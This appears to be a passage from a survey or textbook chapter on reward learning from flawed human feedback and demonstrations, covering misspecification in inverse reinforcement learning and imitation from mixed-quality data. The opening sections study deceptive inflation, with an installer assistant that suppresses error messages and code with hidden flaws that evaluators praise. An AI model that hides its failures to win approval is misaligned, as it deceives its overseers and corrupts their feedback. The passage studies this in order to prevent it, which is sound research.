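When people compare the work of an AI system instead of demonstrating a task, what they fail to see can distort the reward as badly as it did with the robot hand. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the general theory. Let *s* be everything that happened in one run of the system and $G(s)$ its true value to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only the observations *o*, and gives probability $B(s \mid o)$ to each thing that might have happened. The run therefore *seems* to be worth

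$$\hat{G}(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\,G(s),$$

and the evaluator prefers one run to another with probability $\sigma\big(\beta(\hat{G}(o) - \hat{G}(o'))\big)$. The evaluator's values are right and so is the reasoning from belief to choice. A standard reward model, however, takes the comparisons as verdicts on what happened. With unlimited data it learns $\hat{G}$, and the system learns to produce runs that seem good.

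Lang and colleagues derive two ways this goes wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, the system makes the evaluator overestimate it more, and scores higher as a result. In *overjustification*, the system makes the evaluator underestimate it less, but produces less true value. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

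If the same events always produce the same observations, a system that maximizes apparent value (the evaluator's impression) but not true value must show inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal system that has lower apparent value. On average, apparent value equals true value plus overestimation minus underestimation. Since the first system has higher apparent value but lower true value than the optimal one, the evaluator must either overestimate it more, which is inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification.

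In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software while an evaluator reads the log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. In a version with made-up values, half of all installation attempts fail. A success message looks the same with or without the command, and the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant used the command. If the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the command hid a failure and an 80% chance that the assistant skipped the installation.

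| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed normally | 6 | Success | 5.8 |
| Installed, errors suppressed | 5 | Success | 5.8 |
| Failed, error visible | −5 | Error | −5 |
| Failed, error suppressed | −6 | Nothing | −1.2 |
| Skipped | 0 | Nothing | −1.2 |

Installing normally is truly worth 0.5 on average, skipping is worth 0, and installing with errors suppressed is worth −0.5. To the evaluator, they seem to be worth 0.4, −1.2 and 2.3. Training on the evaluator's comparisons therefore teaches the assistant to suppress errors, the worst of the three policies. The assistant would stop learning this only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that an empty log hides a failure, because only then would an empty log look worse than an error message. In the researchers' simulations of this example, the behaviour changed exactly where their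 theory predicted.

Scepticism can also leave the evaluator worse off. Suppose a second package always installs correctly, and a normal installation is worth 6 but leaves no entry in the log. The assistant can make the package produce a long report, which reduces the value to 4 because the evaluator dislikes reading it. If the evaluator thinks a missing entry is equally likely to mean a normal installation or a skipped one, worth 0, they will value that outcome at 3. The assistant then learns to produce the long report, and the evaluator gets 4 instead of 6.

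These problems would disappear if the evaluator knew the assistant's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, because the average impression would then be correct, but this is hardly realistic. The alternative is to tell the learner what the evaluator believes, so that it infers values that would lead someone with those beliefs to make these choices.

Often this still leaves several possible answers. From the comparisons in the table, the learner can infer only that a success message seems to the evaluator to be worth 5.8. Values of 6 for a normal success and 5 for one with errors suppressed fit this, because $0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 5 = 5.8$. But so do 1 and 25, and a learner that settled on those would suppress errors at every opportunity. In general, the learner cannot detect a change to *G* from the comparisons if its effects cancel out under the evaluator's beliefs after every possible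 observation. The values are identifiable, up to a constant, only if no such change could come from assigning rewards to individual states. This condition fails in the paper's version of the error-suppressing example but holds in its version of the long-report example.

Lang and colleagues tested a learner that knew a simulated evaluator's beliefs in four settings, two for each example. This learner found the best policy in three settings, while a standard learner found it in none. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck because the values were ambiguous there under their theory. They also constructed a case in which some values that fit the comparisons lead to worse behaviour than standard training does.

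The learner has to know the teacher's beliefs $B(s \mid o)$ for every observation, which is a demanding requirement. When the values are identifiable, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But people reading a log do not form beliefs about every event behind it, so in most realistic cases a complete $B$ may not exist.

Sometimes the learner is the one missing information. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers systems that receive text and clicks but cannot observe a user's goals or mood. It makes the reward depend on the system's estimate of this hidden state, built up over the whole interaction, and notes that the benefit depends on the estimate's accuracy. A system that works from charts while the nurse looks at the patient is in the same position. Its designers would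 have to model both what the nurse doesn't know and what the system can't see.

### What the evaluator believes about the system's behaviour

Lang and Forré address the problem that nobody has beliefs about everything. They represent an evaluator's values as weights *w* on the features that the evaluator cares about, such as whether a program works and whether it is secure. For a piece of behaviour *x*, $\lambda(x)$ lists the features it has, and $\varepsilon(x)$ lists the features that the evaluator believes it has. The behaviour's true value is $w \cdot \lambda(x)$, but the evaluator's feedback reflects $w \cdot \varepsilon(x)$. A *human belief model* consists of $\lambda$, $\varepsilon$ and the set of weights considered possible.

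In one case they discuss, an evaluator misses a vulnerability in some code. Suppose this evaluator values working code at 5 and a vulnerability at −8.

| Program | Features it has | Features the evaluator sees | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Works | Works | 5 | 5 |
| Obvious flaw | Works, vulnerable | Works, vulnerable | −3 | −3 |
| Hidden flaw | Works, vulnerable | Works | −3 | 5 |
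| Broken | None | None | 0 | 0 |

A standard reward model would rate the program with the hidden flaw as highly as the sound one. A learner that correctly models the evaluator's beliefs can compare the sound program with the broken one to learn that working is worth 5, and with the obviously flawed one to learn that a vulnerability subtracts 8. It can then infer that the program with the hidden flaw is worth −3, even though the evaluator has only praised such programs.

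If the evaluator had never noticed a vulnerability in any program, the comparisons would have fitted every possible cost. Lang and Forré's condition for recovering the true values captures this. They call a belief model *complete* if any change to the weights that leaves all the apparent values the same also leaves all the true values the same. For a change *v* that the model allows, this means

$$v \cdot \varepsilon(x) = 0 \text{ for all } x \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; v \cdot \lambda(x) = 0 \text{ for all } x.$$

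When the condition fails, the remaining ambiguity consists of the differences in true value that such hidden changes would make.

In the ward example, what the learner can infer depends heavily on the choice of features. If pain is a single feature, the nurse's treatment of groaning patients reveals how much the nurse values relieving it, and the learner can apply that weight to quiet patients. If pain in quiet patients is a separate feature, and the nurse never believes that it is present, the learner cannot infer its weight from the nurse's behaviour. Only the second feature list can represent the difference between an inattentive nurse and a callous one, so a designer who chooses the first has already assumed that the nurse is not callous.

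Since nobody knows an evaluator's features and beliefs exactly, Lang and Forré also introduce a weaker requirement. A belief model *covers* the true one if some choice of weights in it reproduces both the evaluator's true values and the apparent ones. This allows the learner to use a longer list of features than the evaluator does. If the covering model is also complete, any weights that fit the feedback give the right values. A longer list is more likely to cover the evaluator's concepts but less likely to be complete, because it allows more changes that would not show up in the feedback.

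They tentatively suggest adapting the internal representations of foundation models (large models trained on broad data) to provide the features. Such a model has probably learned a lot about code and about what people overlook in it, and the approach needs both kinds of knowledge. In terms of the diamond and the vault, the human simulator would supply $\varepsilon$ and the direct translator would supply $\lambda$. The proposal therefore still faces the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. But it makes the human simulator useful, because a learner that can predict the evaluator's mistakes can subtract them.

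### Weighting feedback by what the annotator can judge

A full model of an annotator's beliefs is often more than a developer can hope for, but it may be clear which questions the annotator is competent to judge. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley-Terry model by how well an annotator's feedback should match what the annotator really values. A simple way to write such an adjustment is

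$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \sigma\big(\beta_x\,(R_1 - R_2)\big),$$

where $\beta_x$ is high for questions *x* that the annotator understands and low for others.

Suppose annotators repeatedly compare a short, accurate answer with a long, inaccurate one. They choose the accurate answer 90% of the time on easy questions, but only 30% of the time on an equal number of hard questions, because the long answer looks more thorough. The ordinary model, fitted to the overall rate of 60%, estimates that the accurate answer is better by only 0.41. Setting $\beta_x$ to 1 for easy questions and 0.1 for hard ones raises the estimate to about 1.95, close to the 2.2 that the easy questions alone would give.

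The workshop paper reports that, in a setting where annotators were likely to give unreliable feedback, the adjusted model produced preference models that put more weight on factual accuracy than those from existing methods. This is encouraging, since preference models often reward length and agreement with the user instead. But the designer has to know in advance how reliable the annotators are on each kind of question, and a designer who thought they were experts on the hard questions would gain nothing. This is easier in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, where the designer chooses which features to point out to the demonstrator and can set the rationality levels accordingly.

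Developers can also estimate reliability from the comparisons themselves. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* gives each crowdworker a competence level and estimates it together with the value of each item, going back and forth between the two much as Dawid and Skene's method does. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a variant in which the level, written $\alpha_k$ for annotator *k*, can be negative:

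$$P_k(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(s_i - s_j)\big).$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the values of the two items. When $\alpha_k$ is below zero, the model reverses annotator $k$'s answers, so even someone who reliably picks the worse item provides useful information. But multiplying every $\alpha_k$ and every $s_i$ by −1 leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data fit equally well if the honest annotators are the malicious ones and every good item is bad. This is the same ambiguity, on a smaller scale, as with the nurse who wants suffering and plans backwards. Choosing between the two interpretations requires knowing that a particular annotator, or the majority, is right more often than wrong.

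A single level per annotator also misses mistakes that, like Teacher B's, are confined to one kind of case. Xu, Ye and colleagues let the chance of a wrong label depend on the case. Their method for language models treats a comparison as having two stages: the annotator forms an intention, and outside factors may then flip the label with a probability that varies from one pair to the next. If *p* is the probability that the annotator intends to choose the first answer and $\epsilon_x$ the probability of a flip, the first answer gets the label with probability

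$$(1-\epsilon_x)\,p + \epsilon_x\,(1-p).$$

If the labels favour a quiet patient in pain only 20% of the time, $p = 1$ with $\epsilon_x = 0.8$ fits them as well as $p = 0.2$ with $\epsilon_x = 0$. Correcting Teacher B in this way therefore still requires knowing what the nurse wants.

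## What happens when the model of the teacher is wrong

Inferring values from mistaken behaviour requires a model of the teacher, and that model will be partly wrong. Nobody has a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such an account would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. So it matters whether a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate reward function, or whether a small mismatch between the model and the real teacher (misspecification) can ruin the result.

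Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of how a wrong model of the teacher can mislead a learner. Someone has nine days to write a paper and does it on the last day. Finishing early is slightly better, so a rational person would write it on the first day or never. One learner assumed that the writer was rational apart from random noise, and another also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After six days without any work, the first learner was very confident that the paper was worth less to the writer than the effort. When the writer finally did the work, this learner attributed the whole record to noise and returned roughly to its starting estimate. The second learner never became confident that the paper was worth less to the writer than the effort.

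A person who does care could behave this way. Suppose the work has a value of $-1$, the paper brings a reward of 2.5 a day later, and an outcome *d* days away counts for $1/(1+d)$ of its value. Working today is worth $-1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25$. Working tomorrow seems to be worth $-1/2 + 2.5/3$, or about 0.33, so the writer waits, and makes the same comparison every morning until the deadline. On the last day, the only alternative to working is to get nothing, so the writer works.

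A wrong model can also fit the data better than one that is nearly right. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that thinks the person enjoys boredom, and predicts more of it each day with 99% confidence, is wrong only on day 100. A learner that understands the goal but is vague about the details, and gives each of the 100 actions a probability of 94%, does worse on the usual logarithmic measure (a total loss of 6.2 against 5.6). If a shortcut to the goal then appeared, the first learner would expect the person to ignore it. Steinhardt and Evans accept as reasonable the reply that a correct understanding of the goal should also predict finer details, such as which boring tasks the person chooses. They are not reassured by it, because language models based on grammatical trees had long predicted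 the next word less well than cruder models that ignored grammar.

### Which departures a model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which mismatches the standard models can survive. They treat a model of the teacher as a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Let *g* be the real teacher's planner, *f* the one that the learner assumes, and $R^*$ the true reward function. With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward function $R_h$ that satisfies

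$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

The model *f* is robust to *g* if every such $R_h$ is equivalent to $R^*$. (They also require that *f* would find an equivalent reward function if it were correct, and that it can explain any policy *g* produces.)

Two reward functions can be equivalent in the weak sense that they have the same optimal policies, or in the stronger sense that they rank all policies in the same order. The stronger sense matters when a machine cannot carry out the best policy and has to choose among the others. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions give the same ranking exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The first change multiplies all rewards by a positive number. The second adds a reward for arriving in a state and subtracts it, suitably discounted, on leaving. The third moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing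 the average.

They applied both standards to three models. The optimal model assumes that people always take a best action. The Boltzmann model is the familiar one. The maximum-entropy model assumes that people maximise their expected reward plus a bonus, weighted by $\alpha$, for acting unpredictably.

| Assumed model | The learner finds the right optimal policies if the real teacher... | The learner finds the right ranking if the real teacher... |
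|---|---|---|
| Optimal | fits the model exactly | (no guarantee, even for an optimal teacher) |
| Boltzmann | sometimes takes every action, but takes the best one most often | is Boltzmann-rational, with any $\beta$ |
| Maximum-entropy | meets a condition with no simple description | fits the model, with any $\alpha$ |

The Boltzmann model is thus much more robust to errors about the teacher than the model that assumes an optimal teacher. If it predicts that a nurse treats groaning patients 95% of the time and the real figure is 80%, the learner still concludes that treating them is best. But the inattentive nurse withholds the drug from nine in ten quiet patients in pain, so the best action is the less common one and the guarantee does not apply. Learners that follow the majority label have a similar limit.

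Designers often have to guess $\beta$, and a wrong guess is harmless even for the full ranking. However, the theorem assumes that one value of $\beta$ applies to all of a person's choices, so it doesn't guarantee the ranking when an annotator is reliable on easy questions and careless on hard ones.

### Wrong discount factors and wrong beliefs about the environment

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a nurse can give a drug at once, or run a test first and give it afterwards. The nurse discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step, but the learner assumes 0.95. Take any reward function that explains the nurse's behaviour, add 95 for running the test and subtract 100 for giving the drug afterwards. Under the learner's discount factor these changes cancel, because $95 - 0.95 \times 100 = 0$, so the learner cannot tell the two reward functions apart. Under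 the nurse's discount factor they make testing look better by 5, because $95 - 0.9 \times 100 = 5$. Scaling up both changes would increase the distortion, and reversing their signs would make testing look worse.

Skalse and Abate presumed in 2023 that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct result. They examined this in a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which measures how far apart two reward functions are. The measure first removes from each reward function everything that has no effect on the ranking of policies, and rescales what is left to length 1. Writing $s(R)$ for the result, the distance is

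$$d(R_1,R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2) \rVert.$$

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 if one ranks some policies above others and the second ranks all policies equally. A small distance guarantees that little is lost by optimising one reward function instead of the other.

By this measure, the presumption was wrong in the worst case. As long as actions affect what happens next, a distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed, however close the assumed discount factor is to the real one. The same is true if the learner is even slightly wrong about how the teacher expects the world to respond. Suppose someone steers a robot across a floor they believe is slippery. They expect a step to the right to take the robot straight right or along either of the two diagonals, with equal probability.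 One reward function gives 1 for each of these three moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both treat moves to the left as the exact opposite, a person who believes the floor is slippery will act the same way under both. But if the floor has good grip, a step to the right earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

Skalse and Abate also show that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can matter. If a Boltzmann-rational nurse with $\beta = 1$ values treating a patient 0.01 more than not treating them, the nurse treats the patient 50.25% of the time. If the nurse values it 0.01 less, this falls to 49.75%. The two preferences are opposite, but the behaviour differs by only half a percentage point. Requiring the reward function to be large overall does not help, because its size can come from terms that never affect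 a choice.

Skalse and Abate describe these results as a serious challenge to using IRL to find out what people want. They are worst-case results, though, and a single pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. In the example of the test, a distortion of 5 required rewards of 95 and −100, and if the learner's discount factor were wrong by only 0.001, the same distortion would require rewards in the thousands. Few nurses have values that extreme, and a designer could exclude such reward functions in advance. Skalse and Abate accept that this might avoid some of the negative results, as long as it does not also exclude the true reward function.

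### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, present one result on each side of the question. They represent the reward function as a list of numbers $\theta$, and the learner picks the $\theta$ that makes the demonstrations most probable. They measure the error in the model of the teacher by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. This is the average, over the person's actual choices, of the logarithm of the ratio of the real probability to the assumed one, and it is zero when the model is exact.

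The pessimistic result concerns continuous actions, such as turning a dial. For any set of demonstrations, one can construct a teacher arbitrarily close to the assumed model for whom the squared error in $\theta$ is more than half the largest possible. In the paper's example, a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ determines which end they like. The real person likes low settings but hugely overvalues a tiny band near 1. If the only demonstration falls in that band, the learner concludes that the person likes high settings.

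Hong and colleagues rightly consider this unlikely in practice, because the band has to be so narrow that the person hardly ever lands in it and has to lie exactly where the data happen to be.

Their optimistic result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of the probability of an action against $\theta$. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature *c*, and this must hold for every action in every state, under both the real and the assumed policy. The likelihood then has a single, well-defined peak, and a small error in the model cannot move it far:

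$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\pi^*$ are the true reward and policy, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed policy, and the average on the right is over the states the person visits. The bound on the squared reward error is linear in the model's error, so reducing the model's error a hundredfold shrinks the bound on the reward error itself only tenfold.

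Roughly, the condition is that once an action has become less attractive as $\theta$ rises, it can't become more attractive again as $\theta$ rises further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give an exception, a small grid where moving up is best when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

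The ward can also be an exception, and a less contrived one. If the reward function has a separate weight for pain in quiet patients, patients who groan give no information about that weight, so for them the curve is flat in that direction. Suppose quiet patients in pain are one case in a thousand, and the nurse values treating them at 3 but, through inattention, treats only 10% of them. A Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ would predict 95%. The divergence is about 2.4 for these patients but only 0.0024 on average. The learner nevertheless infers a value of −2.2 instead of 3. An error this large can arise without an adversary if the teacher is usually wrong in a rare kind of case.

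Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one $\theta$ fits the demonstrations best. This removes the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate's examples rely on, and is the main reason the two groups reach such different conclusions. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption fails in most real cases. They add that the distance between two lists of numbers is a poor measure of error, since 0.01 and −0.01 are close but mean opposite things. Hong and colleagues have a bound for wrong discount factors, but it can be so loose that it rules out almost nothing. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, it permits a divergence of 40.

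The experiments were more encouraging than the theory. In three grid worlds, simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, they misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to play. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model. The researchers also recorded Lunar Lander games by ten people, who tended to crash because they did not allow for gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. The inferred reward improved as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this policy.

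Each of these experiments had only one unknown number to infer, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, which leaves little room for the kind of ambiguity that concerns Skalse and Abate. Mixing the right answer into a model is also easier than what most designers have to do, since a real attempt to add a bias may move the model in the wrong direction.

### Biased teachers can be more informative

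Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a teacher's biases can help a learner that models them correctly. They simulated teachers with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and gave a learner the correct model of each. In 20 randomly generated environments, every kind except a distorted perception of gains and losses had some setting at which the learner, given enough data, inferred the reward better than it did from a perfectly rational teacher.

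We can sometimes learn more about a teacher's values when they make mistakes, because a rational person may do the same thing whatever they want. If there are plenty of painkillers, a perfectly rational nurse treats every patient in pain, and we learn nothing about whose pain matters more to the nurse. A Boltzmann-rational nurse with $\beta = 1$ who values treating one patient at 2, treating another at 1, and not treating at 0 will treat the first 88% of the time and the second 73%, so we can infer from the mistakes which patient matters more to the nurse.

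Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated car that had to merge into traffic. With no information about which of four possible reward functions a driver had, a learner would have an average loss of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the loss was still 1.38. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if the reward for speed was high enough, and the loss fell to 0.69.

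The advantage depends on having the right model. When the learner assumed that biased teachers were Boltzmann-rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. In one grid world, for example, a short-sighted person takes the nearer of two rewards because they don't look far enough ahead to consider the other. The learner infers that the farther reward can't be worth much more. This is consistent with the guarantee for the Boltzmann model, which covers only people who take the best action most often.

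An imperfect model of the teacher can still help. In many cases, a learner that knew the kind of bias but had its strength wrong still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that confused two forms of short-sightedness, discounting the future too steeply and ignoring everything beyond a fixed number of steps. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. However, all of their teachers were simulated, and real people combine several biases at once, some of which nobody has described.

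### Options the teacher did not have

A learner may describe a person's reasoning correctly and still be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they did not notice a cheaper, larger one in dull packaging. A robot that thinks the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

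The robot's confidence grows quickly. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the shopper values the flashy packet at 2 more than the dull one or at 2 less. If it uses the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, each purchase multiplies the odds that the shopper prefers the flashy packet by $e^2$, or about 7.4. After three purchases, the odds are about 400 to 1. But the shopper saw only one packet each time and would have bought it under either hypothesis, so the purchases are no evidence of which packet the shopper prefers.

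Freedman and colleagues tested different versions of this mistake in simulated grids, where a person demonstrated a route to a goal past patches of lava. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. Median regret was zero for every version, but average regret varied greatly between versions.

| Where the best option was | How the robot's list compared with the person's | Average regret |
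|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Robot's list had extra options | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Robot's list was missing some options | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Each had options the other lacked | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Robot's list had extra options | 0.23 |
| Only on the robot's list | Each had options the other lacked | 2.06 |

The last row is so much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose someone has only two routes, both through a lot of lava, and takes the slightly better one. If the robot's list leaves out the other bad route but includes several short and safe ones, the person seems to have chosen lava on purpose, and the robot learns the opposite of what they want.

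Freedman and colleagues therefore advise designers to assume too many options rather than too few. A longer list is more likely to include something worse than the person's choice, which keeps the robot from concluding that the person wanted the worst option. The advice limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, since the robot misread the peanut shopper because its list was too long. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed that they had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava. This one extra route led to a regret of 0.67.

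### When a crude model is safer

A detailed model helps only if the teacher has the bias it describes. With the nurse who treats 10% of quiet patients in pain, a crude Boltzmann learner (which infers −2.2) leaves them alone, while one that assumes inattention (and infers 3) treats them all. If the nurse is inattentive, the crude learner loses 3 per patient. But suppose these patients have told the nurse that they don't want the drug, and the nurse is right to withhold it. The detailed learner then loses 2.2 per patient by overriding a good judgement. If *p* is the probability that the nurse is inattentive, the detailed model is the better bet when

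$$3p > 2.2\,(1-p),$$

which means when *p* is above about 42%. With less evidence of inattention than that, the crude model is safer.

The crude model also works better where people mostly get things right. It only has to assume that the best action is the most common one, while a detailed model could introduce an error where there was none. Modelling the bias becomes more useful in a recognisable kind of case where the teacher is usually wrong, as Chan and colleagues found with short-sighted teachers. Even a rough model of the right bias is then likely to do better than the crude model.

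A designer doesn't always have to choose between assuming a bias and assuming rationality. In the example of the late paper, the more successful learner considered both hyperbolic discounting and ordinary rationality possible. It had more ways to explain the writer's delay, so it was slower to conclude that the writer didn't care. A model that allows for a bias without assuming it is more detailed than the Boltzmann model but makes a weaker claim about the teacher, and the harm comes more from overconfident claims than from detail.

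## Imitating demonstrations of mixed quality

A developer who trusts no model of the teacher can fall back on imitation, which makes no claim about what the teacher wants. The copy will then contain the teacher's mistakes, and for behavioural cloning we can say how many. Suppose that teachers take action *a* in a share $q(a \mid s)$ of the recorded cases of state *s*. The average training loss in that state is

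$$-\sum_a q(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s) \;=\; H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\Vert\, \pi).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = q$. So with enough data and a flexible enough network, the clone makes each mistake as often as its teachers did.

Suppose a nurse forgets the painkiller for a random 10% of groaning patients and withholds it from 90% of quiet patients in pain. A clone that samples actions from its learned probabilities makes both errors at the same rates. A clone that always takes its most probable action treats every groaning patient and none of the quiet ones, as would a learner that follows the majority label. Robots often have to choose a position rather than an option from a list, and a clone trained with a squared-error loss then learns the average demonstrated position. If one recording in ten overshoots a hole by 5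 cm and the rest are accurate, the clone overshoots by half a centimetre every time.

Small errors also build up over a long task. A clone that has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and never recovers, completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. On average it spends about 37 of the 100 steps off course, whereas a clone that recovered at once would spend one. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that a clone's total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

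Flawed demonstrations can help a learner recover from mistakes, because a teacher who never drops a block never shows how to pick it up again. Discarding every recording that contains a mistake would also discard the recoveries. Most remedies therefore keep the poor demonstrations and try to limit what the learner copies from them.

### Weighting demonstrations by quality

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, assume that a share $\alpha$ of the recorded state-action pairs comes from an optimal policy and the rest from worse ones. Write *x* for a pair, $p(x)$ for how common it is in the recordings, and $r(x)$ for the probability that it came from the optimal policy. By Bayes' rule, the optimal policy's own behaviour is

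$$p(x \mid \text{optimal}) = \frac{r(x)\,p(x)}{\alpha}.$$

A learner can therefore imitate the optimal policy by weighting each pair by $r(x)/\alpha$. People supply the scores $r(x)$ for some of the pairs, a classifier learns to predict the rest, and the learner imitates the reweighted data. Wu and colleagues did this with an adversarial method called GAIL, which trains one network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrations and rewards the learner when the network mistakes one for the other. Their other algorithm uses no classifier. It mixes the poor part of the data with the learner's own behaviour and trains the learner so that this mixture matches the full set of demonstrations. This algorithm learned more slowly but performed better in the end.

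In tests on simulated robots, a third of the data was optimal and a fifth of the pairs had scores. Both algorithms clearly beat GAIL run without the scores, and they also performed well when the scores contained random noise. But a classifier produced the scores in place of human judges, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when judges share a misconception.

Scoring a demonstration, like comparing two, is easier than performing one, so scores help with slips of execution. They help less with mistakes of judgement, which the scorer may share. Suppose nurses treated 10 of 100 quiet patients in pain, and a doctor who has tested the patients scores each treatment at 0.9 and each omission at 0.05. The treatments then have a total weight of 9 and the omissions 4.5, so the learner treats two-thirds of such patients. A colleague who shares the nurses' beliefs might instead score each treatment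 at 0.5 and each omission at 0.9. The totals are then 5 and 81, and the learner treats only 6% of these patients, fewer than the nurses did.

Other methods learn the weights. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) adjusts them using a separate measure of how good the resulting policy is, but the method still needs some demonstrations worth learning from. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) notes that learned weights tend to shift towards poor demonstrations when those are in the majority.

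It is often easier to find out who gave a demonstration than how good it was. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use this information in a method called ILEED, which resembles Dawid and Skene's way of rating annotators. They assume that demonstrator *i* follows the best policy $\pi^*$ with probability $\rho_i(s)$ and otherwise picks one of the $|A|$ actions at random:

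$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}.$$

The method fits the policy and the expertise levels together to maximize the probability of the recorded actions. Expertise can depend on the state, so the method can represent someone who is good at washing dishes but bad at vacuuming.

Suppose one nurse treats 95% of groaning patients and another treats 75%. With two possible actions, these rates are consistent with a best policy of always treating them and expertise levels of 0.9 and 0.5. But they are equally consistent with a best policy of treating 95%, where the better nurse is a perfect expert and the other has a level of about 0.56. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the best policy can be identified if the skills needed in different states are known and overlap in the right way, because a demonstrator's expertise in one state then constrains their expertise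 in others.

In a simulated task with ten demonstrators, nine of whom acted almost entirely at random, cloning earned a reward of 0.18 and ILEED earned 0.91. In another, each of three demonstrators was good at one of three subtasks and acted mostly at random in the other two. The best demonstrator averaged 0.44 and ILEED averaged 0.70. ILEED's gains were smaller on human data. Six people of varying skill had steered a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod, and ILEED raised the average success rate over seven selections of their recordings from 61.6% to 66.4%. When trained on all the recordings, ILEED and cloning tied at 78%.

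ILEED cannot correct the nurses' main mistake. It assumes every error is random, so when all the nurses fail to treat most quiet patients who are in pain, the best policy it infers must also leave most of those patients untreated.

### Demonstrators with different habits

Real mistakes are rarely uniformly random, so *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces ILEED's random actions with a second policy that is mediocre but purposeful. Each demonstrator mixes the good policy and the mediocre one in an unknown proportion. The paper's method, LEOS-IL, trains a network to predict which demonstrator produced each action. Suppose one demonstrator acts well 90% of the time and another 10%, and both supply equally many recordings. Then a good action came from the better demonstrator with probability 90%, and a poor one with probability 10%, so the network's predictions can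 also be used to grade actions. The method alternates between grading actions and estimating the proportions. It then lets the learner practise with the grades as rewards, and keeps revising the grades.

The recordings would look the same if the good and bad policies were swapped and every proportion *p* were $1-p$. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same reversal for planners and rewards. Pan and colleagues resolve it by asking an expert about a few actions. They used five questions, but a single question worked about as well.

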